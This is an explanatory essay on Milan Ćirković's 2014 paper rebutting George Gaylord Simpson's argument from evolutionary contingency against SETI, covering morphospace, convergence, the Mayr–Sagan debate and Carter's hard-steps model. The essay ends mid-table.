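# Milan Ćirković's "Evolutionary Contingency and SETI Revisited" (2014)

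## What is the paper about, and which argument does it answer?

Milan Ćirković's *Evolutionary Contingency and SETI Revisited* (2014) re-examines an argument that evolution on other planets will almost never produce anyone for us to talk to. The American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson published the argument in *Science* in 1964. Sceptics have used it ever since against the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), the attempt to find other civilisations by their signals or other traces of their technology.

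Ćirković is a Serbian astronomer and philosopher at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade. He writes on SETI and on why we see no aliens, and he takes ideas from science fiction seriously. In *Permanence*, he tested an explanation from a novel by Karl Schroeder. *Biology and Philosophy* published his paper on Simpson in July 2014 (volume 29, pages 539–557). He had already presented the material in a talk at the Oxford Martin School on 19 September 2012. The summary of the talk in IEET's *Evolutionary Contingency and the Search for Life Elsewhere* (2012) matches the opening of the paper's abstract word for word.

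### SETI, contingency and convergence

SETI started with radio. Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison pointed out in 1959 that hydrogen, which is everywhere in the universe, gives off radio waves at 1420 megahertz. They reasoned that any civilisation with radio telescopes would find this out early, so a species trying to get its neighbours' attention would probably broadcast on that frequency. In 1960 Project Ozma listened on it. According to the Taipei Times (2026), it spent 150 hours on two fairly near stars about the size of the Sun and picked up nothing unusual.

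In 1950, before anyone had listened for aliens, Enrico Fermi asked over lunch with other physicists at Los Alamos where the aliens were, according to Astronomy's *Where are they?* (2016). His question grew into the Fermi paradox. Many stars in the Galaxy are much older than the Sun, so if civilisations arise easily, some have had ample time to spread or leave signs we could notice, yet we have noticed none. One way to resolve the paradox is to deny that civilisations arise easily, as Simpson did on biological grounds. Ćirković has elsewhere listed Simpson's argument among the three classic ones for doubting SETI, along with the Fermi paradox and the physicist Brandon Carter's 1983 argument from how late in the Sun's life we appeared.

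The biological grounds for Simpson's argument are what biologists now call contingency. An evolutionary outcome is contingent when it depends on particular past events, so that a different history would have given a different outcome. If the asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs had missed, there would very likely be no people. This rough definition is enough for Simpson's argument, though philosophers disagree about the exact one. Wong, in *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability*, notes that most accounts appeal to some causal structure, such as a path-dependent chain of events leading to the outcome.

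Convergence, the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages, counts against contingency. Whales, for example, descend from land mammals but have much the same outline as fish because both adapted to life in water. *Life Beyond Earth and the Evolutionary Synthesis* (Vakoch 2013), a history of what biologists have written about aliens, reports this example from the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, along with the biologist Ernst Mayr's count of at least forty separate origins of the eye. If intelligence, like the eye, tends to evolve independently, other planets may well have it.

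The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Simon Conway Morris held opposite views on whether evolution would repeat itself. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould expected a different result every time the history of life was replayed. In *Life's Solution* (2003), Conway Morris expected much the same result every time, including something like us. Gould nevertheless criticised Simpson's argument against SETI for treating the rarity of humans as if it settled the chances of any other intelligence, which he thought remained open. Conway Morris doesn't expect us to have company, because he thinks life itself hardly ever gets started, and he subtitled his book *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*. *No banana-eating snakes or flying donkeys are to be found here*, a review in Times Higher Education, criticises him for merely moving the improbable event from humans back to the origin of life. Ćirković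 discusses both men only where they bear on Simpson, whose argument is the paper's target throughout.

### Simpson's four probabilities

Simpson was hard to ignore. He was a professor at Harvard and had helped to build the modern synthesis, the theory that joined Darwin's natural selection to genetics in the 1930s and 1940s. He gave his article the title "The Nonprevalence of Humanoids", and he was careful about the last word. A humanoid, in his sense, is a natural living organism with intelligence comparable to ours "in quantity and quality", and hence able to communicate with us. Its body need not be like ours, and neither need its way of communicating. (In everyday speech a humanoid is a thing shaped like a human, and a good part of Ćirković's criticism is that Simpson slides back into that sense.)

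Simpson divided the path from a universe full of stars to a humanoid into four successive events and judged the likelihood of each using adjectives rather than numbers.

| What has to happen | Simpson's estimate |
|---|---|
| Suitable planets exist | "fair" |
| Life arises on them | "far lower but appreciable" |
| That life evolves "in a predictable way" | "exceedingly small" |
| Such evolution leads eventually to humanoids | "almost negligible" |

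Each is a fraction, so their product is smaller than any of them, and Simpson judged it "probably not significantly greater than zero".

The argument depends on the last two estimates, which Simpson supported with the fossil record and the theory he had helped to create. In the fossils, as Vakoch quotes him, there is "no central line leading steadily" from single-celled organisms to man. The theory explains this because mutation and recombination (the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction) produce variants, and selection keeps a few of them, depending on the surroundings at the time. If the starting point, or any later stage in the history of the organisms or their environment, had been different, the species at the end of the chain would be different too. Simpson concluded that man could evolve again on another planet only if its history had matched the Earth's in all essentials for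 some billions of years.

Simpson anticipated the obvious reply that SETI researchers aren't looking for duplicates of man. In a passage that Counterbalance's *Could E.T. Call Home?* quotes at length, he asked whether a different planetary history might still produce "humanoids in a broader sense", quite unlike us and comparably intelligent. He granted that the question has no categorical answer, but argued that anything enough like us for a "real communication of thought" is extremely unlikely to exist within our reach, because such a long and intricate set of causes produced our own species. The whole dispute depends on whether facts about our species can support a conclusion about every possible intelligent one.

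Simpson's argument also has a problem of scale, which he partly acknowledged. He cited the astronomer Harlow Shapley's "highly conservative" figure of 100 million earthlike planets in the observable universe. With that many planets, the expected number of humanoid species falls below one only if the remaining three probabilities multiply to less than one in 100 million. They may well do so, but we can't derive numerical values for "exceedingly small" and "almost negligible" from the fossil record of a single planet.

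Simpson also complained about money and scientific standing. He mocked the scientists who were then founding exobiology, the study of life beyond Earth, because their science "has yet to demonstrate that its subject matter exists" (quoted by Today in Science History from his book of the same year). He wrote that the United States was spending billions of dollars a year on space programmes and tying up engineers and scientists it badly needed, with alien life as one of the main "reasons, or excuses". He thought biologists could learn more about possible life elsewhere by studying organisms on Earth.

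Simpson also called the enterprise a gamble "at the most adverse odds with history". Ćirković reads this remark as applying to SETI, and somewhat in SETI's favour, since a gambler at long odds may still have a reason to play and the search could test how much contingency matters. But Darling, in *Simpson, George Gaylord (1902–1984)*, says that Simpson was writing specifically about the search for life on Mars. Simpson also went on to compare continued gambling to "a wild spree", which suggests that he was not recommending a long-odds experiment. Ćirković is more convincing when he says that Simpson stopped short of calling such searches unjustified in principle, and that later sceptics took that step.

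### What astronomers have learned since

Ćirković begins his reply with astronomy, using the example of Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin. In 1903 Wallace wrote a book arguing that the Earth is probably the only inhabited planet in the solar system, and some modern sceptics claim him as a forerunner. Ćirković objects that Wallace assumed a tiny universe, an idea astronomers have long since abandoned, and that a conclusion based on bad astronomy cannot simply be carried over once the astronomy changes. He thinks a similar objection applies to Simpson.

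In 1964 astronomers had not confirmed any planet around another star. Simpson mentioned one claimed discovery, at Barnard's Star, which turned out to be an instrumental error. He accepted that many planetary systems probably exist, but he thought observing them directly was "far beyond our present capabilities or any reasonable extrapolation from them". Astronomers found the first planet around a Sun-like star in 1995, and by February 2013 Ćirković could count more than 860 known exoplanets. The number of confirmed planets had reached 6,445 by early October 2026, according to IPAC's *(More Than) One Thousand TESS Planets!*, though most of them are nothing like the Earth. For the Galaxy as a whole, Ćirković cites a 2003 estimate of between 75 and 300 billion planetary systems.

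Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand, whom Ćirković quotes, pointed out in 2005 that astrophysicists searched for black holes for decades before they had compelling evidence of any. By Simpson's standard, that search was not science, and neither was the study of planets around other stars until 1995. These examples refute Simpson's complaint that exobiology has no subject matter, or at least make it look odd.

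The discovery of planets around other stars does little to weaken Simpson's argument itself. Suppose his "fair" chance of suitable planets meant one in four. Raising it to certainty would multiply the final probability by only four, which would still leave it close to zero. The discoveries matter mainly because a case against SETI can no longer rest on a shortage of planets and has to rest on biology.

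Ćirković says little about the second probability, the origin of life, remarking only that Simpson did not find it improbable under the right conditions. That is a generous reading. Simpson's phrase "far lower but appreciable" is fairly guarded, and Darling reports that Simpson thought the step from large molecules to living cells was great enough to make life rare. The number of planets does not affect how likely that step is.

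### An early "rare Earth" argument, with one factor too many

Most people who cite Simpson remember only the part about contingency. Ćirković thinks they have missed that the argument multiplies several small probabilities, and he credits Simpson with one of the first "rare Earth" arguments. The name comes from *Rare Earth*, a 2000 book by Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee, who argued that microbes are probably common in the Galaxy but complex life is very rare, because it needs many separate conditions, each of them unlikely, to hold at once on the same planet. Simpson had reached a similar result in 1964. The main difference is that Ward and Brownlee treat the appearance of animals as the critical stage, while Simpson has life evolving "in a predictable way" in place of that stage.

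Simpson never explained this requirement, and Ćirković cannot see what it adds. Simpson may have been denying that evolution converges so strongly that any intelligent alien would resemble us. That denial may be correct, but it is irrelevant, because a radio telescope can detect a signal whatever the sender looks like. Or Simpson may have been claiming that, on a large scale, evolution on a planet can go in any direction or in none. Ćirković imagines a near-twin of the Earth where life has never got beyond bacteria and similar single cells. Darwin's theory allows this, and life on Earth stayed at that stage for about three quarters of its history. Such a planet is no use to SETI, but this only means that humanoids are less likely to evolve there, which Simpson's fourth probability already covers.

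One can push this further than Ćirković does. Given a planet with life, the full chance of humanoids has two parts:

P(humanoids) = P(predictable) × P(humanoids if predictable) + P(unpredictable) × P(humanoids if unpredictable)

Simpson's multiplication includes the first part but not the second. Yet he believed that evolution on Earth had been unpredictable, and it still produced us, so the only case he knew of belongs to the part he left out. That part may also be tiny, but the "exceedingly small" chance of predictable evolution doesn't show that it is. Without that factor, the biological case rests on a single estimate of how likely life, once it exists, is to lead by any route to a species we could detect.

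### The paper's thesis

The physicist Paul Davies, who supports SETI, has called Simpson's argument "the most powerful and persuasive argument of all", and opponents of SETI used it with considerable success in fights over funding. Ćirković answers that the argument does not justify ending the search. In its usual form, it does not justify the step from the rarity of humans to the rarity of intelligence. He thinks a repaired version, which he takes from Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, is stronger than Simpson's own but still not decisive. In this version, we can detect intelligent species only during a brief phase of their development.

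Ćirković does not want biologists to drop the subject, and he criticises SETI researchers for having ignored evolutionary theory for so long. He proposes treating Simpson's argument as a research programme, a set of open questions about how far evolution depends on accident and how far it repeats itself, which SETI can help investigate. Searches are cheap by the standards of space science. We would learn an enormous amount from a detection, and Ćirković thinks we would learn something about contingency and convergence even from a failed search, though silence alone could not show whether intelligence seldom evolves in the Galaxy or evolves and we miss it.

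## Does the rarity of humans show that intelligence is rare?

Ćirković set out Simpson's biological case as a formal argument with four premises and a conclusion, since Simpson had never done so himself. The premises compare regions of a morphospace, an abstract space in which each point is a possible form of organism and each dimension is a trait.

Coiled shells have a simple morphospace. A shell is a tube that coils round an axis and widens as it grows. Suppose we record only how much the tube widens with each turn and how far each turn slips down the axis. Every possible shell is a point on a flat sheet. A nautilus, whose coil doesn't slip down the axis, lies on one edge of the sheet. A tall, narrow spire, which widens slowly and slips a long way, lies far from that edge. The palaeontologist David Raup mapped a space like this in the 1960s, using more traits, and found that real shells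 leave most of it empty. A morphospace for whole organisms would need a vast number of dimensions. Nobody has built one, and Ćirković uses the idea as a way of thinking rather than a measurement.

In paraphrase, his reconstruction, which he calls Simpson's contingency argument, runs as follows:

1. Humans are an intelligent species, able to communicate, and they exist in the Galaxy now.
2. Beings shaped like humans fill a negligible part of morphospace.
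3. Across a large enough set of habitable planets, intelligent communicating species evolve at a rate proportional to the part of morphospace they fill.
4. That part coincides with the part that humanoids fill.
5. So we have a negligible chance of detecting another such species in the Galaxy.

Ćirković accepts the first three lines. He describes the second as Copernicanism applied to evolution, meaning that the human body has no special place among possible bodies, just as the Earth has no special place in the cosmos. His "prime suspect" is line 4, which equates intelligent species with humanoids.

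### From "humanoids" to "man"

Line 4 is a problem because "humanoid" has two meanings. Simpson defines the word by intelligence, not by body. In that sense, line 4 is true by definition, but it has no connection with line 2, which is about bodies. In the everyday sense, the lines connect and the conclusion follows, but we need a reason to believe that every intelligent species is shaped roughly like us. Ćirković's example is the Formics, the insect-like aliens in Orson Scott Card's novels. They are humanoids in Simpson's sense, since the plot depends on communicating with them, but they aren't shaped like humans.

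Ćirković points out that Simpson moves between the two meanings in consecutive sentences. Simpson first rejects as "plainly false" the assumption that humanoids will eventually appear wherever life gets started, then discusses the chance of "duplicating man". Ćirković allows that this may have been a slip of the pen, but he thinks most later sceptics have exploited the ambiguity. Simpson's argument from the fossil record is also about humans specifically. As Vakoch quotes it, it ends with the conclusion that after a different chain of causes "Homo sapiens would not exist". Simpson is surely right about that, but some other species might still have built radio telescopes.

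Gould had already made this objection in his essay "SETI and the Wisdom of Casey Stengel", reprinted in a 1985 collection of his. He wrote that people who use evolutionary theory to rule out extraterrestrial intelligence commit "the classic fallacy of substituting specifics" for classes (quoted in Darling, *Gould, Stephen Jay (1941–2002)*). They treat the specific claim that humanoids won't evolve twice as if it were the general claim that evolution elsewhere won't produce intelligent beings of any kind. Gould thought he had a good argument against anything like a human body evolving on another planet, but he said he could not extend it to intelligence in general.

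Card games show why we can't infer that intelligence is rare from the rarity of humans. If you deal thirteen cards from a full pack, the chance of any exact hand is about 1 in 635 billion. Yet the chance of getting at least one ace is about 70%, because so many different hands contain one. Getting all thirteen cards in one suit is almost as unlikely as getting any exact hand, because there are only four such hands. So to work out how common a class of hands is, we need to know how many hands belong to it, and we don't know how many of evolution's possible outcomes include intelligence.

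The geneticist H. J. Muller, another founder of the modern synthesis, expected alien bodies to vary widely but, as Vakoch reports, regarded intelligence as a natural product of evolution. He published this view in 1961, three years before Simpson's article. According to Scientific American, Carl Sagan, who had once worked with Muller, later argued that many evolutionary pathways, each unlikely, could add up to a substantial chance of intelligence.

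Gould was more cautious than either of them. He signed a petition supporting SETI, but only because he believed there was some finite chance of finding intelligence. In the same essay, he disputed the physicist Frank Tipler's argument that any advanced civilisation would have sent probes to colonise the Galaxy. He replied, in a passage that Centauri Dreams reproduces, that he had enough trouble predicting the people closest to him.

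Gould's later book, *Wonderful Life*, is harder to reconcile with the essay. In it, he wrote that if we replayed the history of life from the time of the Burgess Shale (a deposit of very early animal fossils), the chance of getting "anything like human intelligence" would be "vanishingly small". That sounds like a claim about a class. Perhaps he meant only human-like intelligence. Or he may have thought that a tiny chance on one planet still leaves a fair chance somewhere among a great many planets. Whether it does depends on how tiny the chance is, and Gould gave no figure.

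### How small is negligible?

Ćirković presents the disagreement as two cases. In case A, intelligent beings of every shape together fill an absurdly small fraction of morphospace, such as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. In case B, they fill a sizeable part. Simpson's argument requires case A, and Ćirković identifies Gould's reply with case B.

Suppose the Galaxy has 10¹⁰ habitable planets (a round number chosen for the arithmetic, not an estimate) and that the fraction of morphospace equals the chance that an intelligent species evolves on a given planet. The expected number of such species is then the number of planets multiplied by that chance.

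| Chance per planet | Expected number of intelligent species |
|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻⁹⁰, in effect none |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.01 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 |
| 10⁻² | 100 million |

A chance of one in a million is nowhere near "sizeable", yet it gives 10,000 intelligent species over the history of the Galaxy. Most of us would call both one in a million and one in a trillion negligible in everyday life, but with this many planets, we are very probably alone if the chance is one in a trillion and very probably not if it is one in a million.

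The same arithmetic makes line 4 less decisive than Ćirković suggests. Suppose Gould is right, and intelligent beings fill a region of morphospace a million times larger than the human-shaped one. If the human-shaped region is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of morphospace, the larger region is 10⁻⁹⁴, and the Galaxy is still empty. Now suppose line 4 is exactly true, and only human-shaped beings can be intelligent. If they fill a millionth of morphospace, the Galaxy has produced 10,000 intelligent species. We can't work out how many intelligent species there are by comparing the two regions. For that we need the absolute chance per planet, which nobody has measured.

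Calling human evolution contingent doesn't establish how probable it was either. On Wong's account, a contingent outcome has a probability between zero and one over a stated range of evolutionary scenarios, which could be 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or 10⁻⁶. Our own existence is not much help in estimating this probability, because any species that asks the question must already have evolved, however unlikely that was.

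Ćirković accepts that biologists will need to do much more research before they can tell case A from case B. Until then, Simpson's argument is a poor reason to stop searching, even for someone who suspects case A is true.

### Was Simpson confused about humanoids?

Ćirković's charge that Simpson played on two meanings of "humanoid" is only partly fair. Simpson also asked about "humanoids in a broader sense" and judged them extremely unlikely too. By these he meant beings with minds enough like ours that we could exchange thoughts with them, and a Formic could have such a mind.

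Simpson even came close to Gould's distinction, since he saw that intelligence might evolve for its usefulness even where humans could not. In another passage, which Ćirković quotes while discussing whether intelligence might destroy itself, Simpson says he believes that any close approximation of *Homo sapiens* elsewhere is effectively ruled out, but adds that the question is "not quite closed" because manlike intelligence is "a marvelous adaptation, especially in its breadth".

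Simpson lacked evidence for the broader verdict. In the passage that Counterbalance quotes, his reasons all concern the causes of our own species, which seem "more appallingly unique" the more we learn about them. He adds that if humans were inevitable under the precise conditions of our history, such an occurrence is all the more nearly impossible elsewhere. But his inference holds only if those conditions were necessary for any intelligent species, and not just sufficient to produce humans. They were very likely necessary for a species exactly like ours, but he gives no reason to think they were necessary for other intelligent species.

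A sceptic could try to fill the gap by arguing that only a mind like ours leads to technology. According to Vakoch, the palaeontologist Owen Lovejoy thought in 1981 that intelligence could be quite common on other planets but that human-like cognition would be much rarer, because it resulted from our specific evolutionary path. The sceptic could then replace the human shape in line 4 with human cognition, but would still have to show that no other kind of mind could build a transmitter, and can't do so from the history of the human lineage alone.

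Some later readers have taken Simpson's article to be about what aliens look like. *Xenology*, a survey of ideas about extraterrestrial life, puts Simpson in the "non-humanoid camp" in a dispute over the best body shape for intelligent aliens. Conway Morris (2003), in *The non-prevalence of humanoids?*, a chapter that borrows Simpson's title, starts from the question of whether advanced aliens would be vaguely like us or too strange even to recognise. He thinks most people expect the strange kind, and that this probably owes as much to Simpson as to anyone. If strange bodies were all that Simpson had predicted, SETI researchers could agree with him and carry on listening. His argument threatens their work only if it also covers strange beings with transmitters, and for those he offered an opinion with little behind it. (Whether we could detect beings with whom we could never converse is a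 separate matter, which his verdict doesn't cover.)

### Why volume is not probability

Ćirković accepts line 3 too readily. This is the claim that the rate at which intelligent species evolve is proportional to the volume they fill in morphospace. He calls it a reasonable consequence of how we understand random events, and compares it to Boltzmann's formula for the entropy of a gas, S = k ln W, where W is the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside and k is a constant. A gas spreads through a room because far more arrangements of its molecules are spread out than bunched up in a corner. This reasoning works because each arrangement is about as likely as any other.

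A trait can be rare among possible organisms and still evolve often. Evolution starts from particular ancestors and proceeds by small heritable changes, and natural selection keeps the changes that help organisms survive and reproduce. Animals with eyes must make up a tiny fraction of all possible organisms, but eyes have evolved at least forty times, by Mayr's count, because seeing is so useful.

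Mutation also produces some forms more often than others, even before selection acts. *The structure of the genotype-phenotype map* (2015) examines this in RNA, which folds into different shapes depending on its sequence. Shapes with three stacks (runs of paired bases) turn up repeatedly, even though there are many more possible shapes with ten stacks. The paper attributes this to far more sequences folding into some shapes than others, which makes random mutations much more likely to produce those shapes. According to *From genotypes to organisms* (2020), such biases often span many orders of magnitude.

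The chance of evolving a form also depends on the starting point. *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause* (2018) gives a simplified case in which an RNA molecule can evolve into either of two new shapes, and exactly 13 sequences produce each. The molecule is still more likely to evolve into one than the other, because more of its possible mutations lead there. This shows that we can't infer the chance of evolving a form from the volume it fills. But RNA is very different from brains, and these results don't show whether evolution is biased towards intelligence or away from it.

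This matters for Ćirković's diagnosis because convergence can defeat Simpson's argument without challenging line 4. In 1964, the year of Simpson's article, the oceanographer Robert Bieri argued that chemistry and the available forms of energy constrain life so tightly that intelligent aliens would probably "look an awful lot like us". Someone who agrees with Bieri can accept that human-shaped beings fill a tiny part of morphospace and that intelligent beings fill the same part, and reject only the claim that evolution rarely reaches it. Ćirković himself says that Simpson's argument is refuted by Conway Morris's strong view of convergence, on which habitable planets tend to produce intelligent bipeds. But that view can refute the argument only if line 3 is false, and Ćirković had accepted line 3 as reasonable.

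Ćirković also conflates the two objections when he names the SETI supporters Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway, along with Gould, as people who deny that intelligence is rare. He says this denial amounts to giving intelligent beings a much larger region than humanoids. But Vakoch reports that MacGowan and Ordway expected most intelligent land animals on other planets to have two legs and two arms. They could think intelligence was common without thinking that intelligent beings had many different body shapes.

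Ćirković offers a weaker form of line 3, in which the rate only has to increase with volume, not be strictly proportional to it. This premise is easier to believe, but the conclusion no longer follows from it. For example, it allows the chance of intelligence to be the fiftieth root of the volume, though nobody has proposed such a rule. A volume of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would then give a chance of one in a hundred per planet, or 100 million intelligent species among 10¹⁰ planets.

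The volume also depends on the scale we use to draw the space. For example, suppose that shells' tubes can widen by a factor of 1 to 100 with each turn. On an ordinary scale, shells with a factor below 10 occupy about 9% of the range. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same length, the same shells occupy half of it. Biologists can choose whichever scale suits their purpose.

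One could repair line 3 by weighting each region of morphospace by how likely evolution is to reach it. Line 3 would then be true by definition, but line 2 would need a new defence. The claim that human-shaped beings fill a negligible part of the space would now mean that evolution very rarely produces them, which doesn't follow from the Copernican point that the human body has no special place.

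Ćirković's other support for line 2 is Mayr's observation that only one of the billions of species on Earth has evolved intelligence. This is a frequency among species, but SETI depends on the frequency among planets. If one species in a billion becomes intelligent and a planet produces a billion species, we should expect about one intelligent species per planet. We can't trust that rate either, since it comes from Earth, where we were bound to find at least one intelligent species. A sceptic who wants to argue from biology has to show that evolution seldom produces intelligence from any of its many possible starting points.

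## Is intelligence something evolution tends to repeat?

Ernst Mayr thought the history of life on Earth showed that evolution does not tend to repeat intelligence. He argued this against Carl Sagan in the mid-1990s, in an exchange published as *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*.

Mayr counted the groups of organisms that never evolved high intelligence. For 2 billion years, life consisted only of bacteria and similar simple cells, and none of their 50 to 100 lineages became intelligent. Cells with a nucleus then gave rise to fungi, plants and animals. Of the 60 to 80 main groups of animals, only the chordates led to "genuine intelligence". Within the chordates only the vertebrates did so, within the vertebrates only the mammals, and within the mammals only one of about 24 orders. Mayr guessed that the Earth has had as many as 50 billion species, only one of which was intelligent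 enough to found a civilisation. Eyes, by contrast, evolved scores of times. He could think of only two reasons for the difference, either that natural selection doesn't favour high intelligence or that high intelligence is extraordinarily hard to acquire.

Most of these failures are weaker evidence than they seem. Sagan replied that the early single-celled organisms did evolve intelligence, since they are our ancestors. We could also tell Mayr's story about any species. The ancestors of giraffes belonged to one of dozens of animal groups, and then to one of 24 orders of mammals, but we see that pattern only because we picked the giraffe first and then traced its ancestry. The comparison with eyes is the better part of Mayr's argument, because it counts separate origins instead of species.

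Sagan also accused Mayr of trying to "have it both ways". If we can generalise from Earth, then a typical Earth-like planet produces a technological species well before its star dies. If one planet is too few to generalise from, then Mayr's figure of one in 50 billion isn't evidence about other planets either.

Sagan was right about the inconsistency, but his own generalisation is no safer. We were bound to find one intelligent species on Earth, our own, but we could have found others. Traces of a technological dinosaur species would have been strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily. The number of separate origins of intelligence on Earth is therefore some of the best evidence for choosing between Ćirković's cases A and B, as long as nothing has hidden or prevented other origins.

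### How much convergence does SETI need?

Simon Conway Morris thinks there are few obstacles to the evolution of intelligence. According to the University of Cambridge, he argues in *The Runes of Evolution* (2015) that limbs, brains and intelligence are "almost guaranteed" on any Earth-like planet, along with shark-like predators, mangroves and mushrooms. One of his examples is the octopus, whose eye works much like ours even though our last common ancestor, about 550 million years ago, had no such eye. Octopuses and some birds also play socially, which he takes as a sign that human-like intelligence is convergent too. He explains that only a tiny fraction of conceivable organisms would work, so evolution keeps arriving at the same ones.

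In 2003 Conway Morris argued that we seem to be alone because it is hard for life to start. In the later book he expects life to evolve "wherever it can", so he can no longer explain it that way, and he says that "we should not be alone, but we are".

Ćirković calls this position extreme, and he is especially doubtful about Conway Morris's suggestion that "smiling bipeds" could live on distant planets. SETI requires a much weaker assumption, and Ćirković prefers to assume only that intelligence is an advantage, regardless of body type. If many lineages can also evolve a nervous system that learns, then without humans some other animal, not necessarily a mammal, would have become intelligent.

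Even this weaker assumption needs more support than Ćirković gives it. Sagan put it as "it is better to be smart than to be stupid", and Mayr replied that bacteria, fungi and plants should then have become smart too. Mayr's reply goes too far, since an oak tree can't move and so has little use for a brain, but it does show that intelligence is useful only in some ways of life. Every stage in the evolution of intelligence must also be advantageous at the time, because selection cannot favour a bigger brain for benefits that only distant descendants will get.

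Convergence is easiest to predict where physics leaves few options, as with the streamlined shape that whales share with fish. The palaeontologist George McGhee, quoted by Orgogozo (2015) in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, has predicted the same shape for any large, fast animals in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa. Nobody has identified a similar constraint that leads animals to develop technology. Orgogozo also warns that biologists tend to pick out striking cases of convergence and look for a shared cause afterwards, so we can't infer from a long list of such cases how often evolution fails to converge.

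### Innovations that seem to have happened only once

An evolutionary singularity is a trait or transition that appears to have arisen only once. UC Davis' *Life, the Remake* describes a 2006 study in which the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij compared 23 supposed singularities with 55 innovations that had evolved repeatedly. The singularities included the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language. Live Science lists eyes, ears and the injection of venom among the repeated innovations.

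Vermeij found that most of the singularities were more than half a billion years old. He suspected that many of them had happened several times, but that the other lineages had died out without leaving fossils. Otherwise, evolution must have been less repetitive in the distant past, and he saw no good reason for that.

Evidence that a trait evolved more than once could easily disappear. Plants and most algae owe their photosynthesis to an ancient cell that swallowed a bacterium and kept it, which biologists long thought had happened only once. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, point out that the amoeba *Paulinella* also acquired photosynthesis in much the same way, from a different bacterium, about 100 million years ago. We know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more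 than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly never have learned of this second origin.

Human language is too recent to fit this explanation. Feathers and turtle shells, also on Vermeij's list, are exceptions too, since they are less than half a billion years old. Speech leaves no fossils, but a species that used it to develop technology would leave tools, and some of them would survive for a few million years. Mills and colleagues note that traces of an industrial civilisation from hundreds of millions of years ago might be hard to recognise today. We therefore can't be certain that we were the first, but nobody has found any sign of predecessors.

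Vermeij and Tracy Thomson later catalogued 96 new traits in the fossil record of molluscs, according to UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks Has Declined*. Of these, 46 appeared in the first 96 million years, or about one every 2 million years. The other 50 took 444 million years, or about one every 9 million. Vermeij thinks that events early in a history are unique and that repetition comes later. If that also holds for technology, we may be too early to have seen a repeat.

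### Does the first intelligent species block the second?

Ćirković notes in passing, citing Vermeij, that intelligence may never evolve again if the first species to develop technology prevents others from following. If that happens, a single case is little evidence of how likely intelligence was to evolve.

Something similar may have happened with the use of sunlight for energy. Organisms evolved this ability at least twice, using two quite different pigments. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* argues that the two systems divided the available opportunities between them and left no room for a third. On this account, rare innovations aren't independent events, because an early success changes the odds of later ones.

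Humans may well be preventing other technological species from evolving now. We occupy every continent, and we may have helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction. But pre-emption can only explain what has happened since we arrived. Before that, animals existed for more than 500 million years with no technological species to hold them back. Our species has existed for less than a thousandth of that time.

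Charles Lineweaver, an astrobiologist at the Australian National University, argued in an exchange of letters in Inference (2022) that evolution continued for tens of millions of years on continents with no human ancestors and produced nothing like us. Convergence was common in Australia, where Orgogozo counts thirteen marsupials that correspond to mammals elsewhere, including wolves, anteaters and flying squirrels. But none of the thirteen corresponds to humans. Still, tens of millions of years on a few continents is a short test if technology normally takes hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

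### Was intelligence held back by a mass extinction?

Ćirković suggests that the end-Permian extinction 251 million years ago, the worst of the past half-billion years, is one reason intelligence took so long to appear. He says that relative brain size rose quickly from the Cambrian, about 540 million years ago, until the extinction, and more slowly afterwards. He argues that the extinction didn't have to happen, and that without it intelligent beings might have appeared much earlier and looked nothing like humans.

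He measures relative brain size by the encephalization quotient, or EQ, but defines it as the ratio of brain mass to body mass. The standard definition divides an animal's actual brain mass by the brain mass we would expect for an animal of its size. For mammals, a common version is:

EQ = brain mass ÷ (0.12 × body mass^⅔), with both masses in grams

The difference matters because small animals have large brains for their weight. A 20-gram mouse has a brain of about 0.4 grams, or 2% of its body weight, which is about the same share as in a human. Ćirković's definition therefore rates the two as equal, while the standard one gives a human about 7 and a mouse about 0.5.

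The trend itself is doubtful. The formula comes from living mammals, and it is much harder to apply to the fishes and early land animals that lived before the extinction, whose brains often didn't fill their skulls. The groups with the largest relative brains, birds and mammals, both evolved after the extinction. By Mayr's dates, the human brain grew almost entirely in the past 3 million years, which is not a slower pace. Relative brain size can also fall. After the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, mammals' bodies at first grew faster than their brains, and relative brain size took about 10 million years to start rising again.

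Even if the largest brain size has risen over time, that wouldn't show that evolution favours intelligence. If brain size drifted up and down at random in thousands of lineages that all started with tiny brains, the largest brain would still tend to get larger, because tiny brains have far more room to grow than to shrink. Ćirković needs only the claim that a different history could have led to a different intelligent species, but his brain-size argument does little to make that claim more likely.

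### Hard steps, or a slow planet?

Brandon Carter had a more pessimistic explanation for our late arrival. The Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years, and we appeared after roughly 4.5 billion. Carter asked how long intelligent observers would take to evolve on average if the Sun lasted forever. If that average were much less than 10 billion years, we should have appeared when the Sun was younger. If it were about the same, that would be an odd coincidence, since nothing obvious connects the pace of evolution with the life of a star. Carter concluded that the average must be far longer than the Sun's lifetime, so observers never evolve on most planets.

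He attributed this to a few hard steps, each unlikely to happen in the time available. The chance of completing *n* such steps by time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. Among the few planets that succeed, half do so in the first half of their habitable lifetime if there is one hard step, but only a sixteenth do if there are four. On average, they finish *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through that lifetime. Scientists now expect the Earth to become uninhabitable long before the Sun dies, which puts us about 80% of the way through and would fit four hard steps.

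Mills and colleagues reviewed the many proposals for what these steps were and chose the five most popular. They then looked for ways each could seem unique without being improbable.

| Candidate hard step | How it might look unique without being unlikely |
|---|---|
| Origin of life | Life began several times and one line survived, or the first life crowded out later starts |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | The first bacteria to manage it outcompeted any rivals |
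| Complex cells with a nucleus | Similar mergers of simpler cells took place, but their descendants died out |
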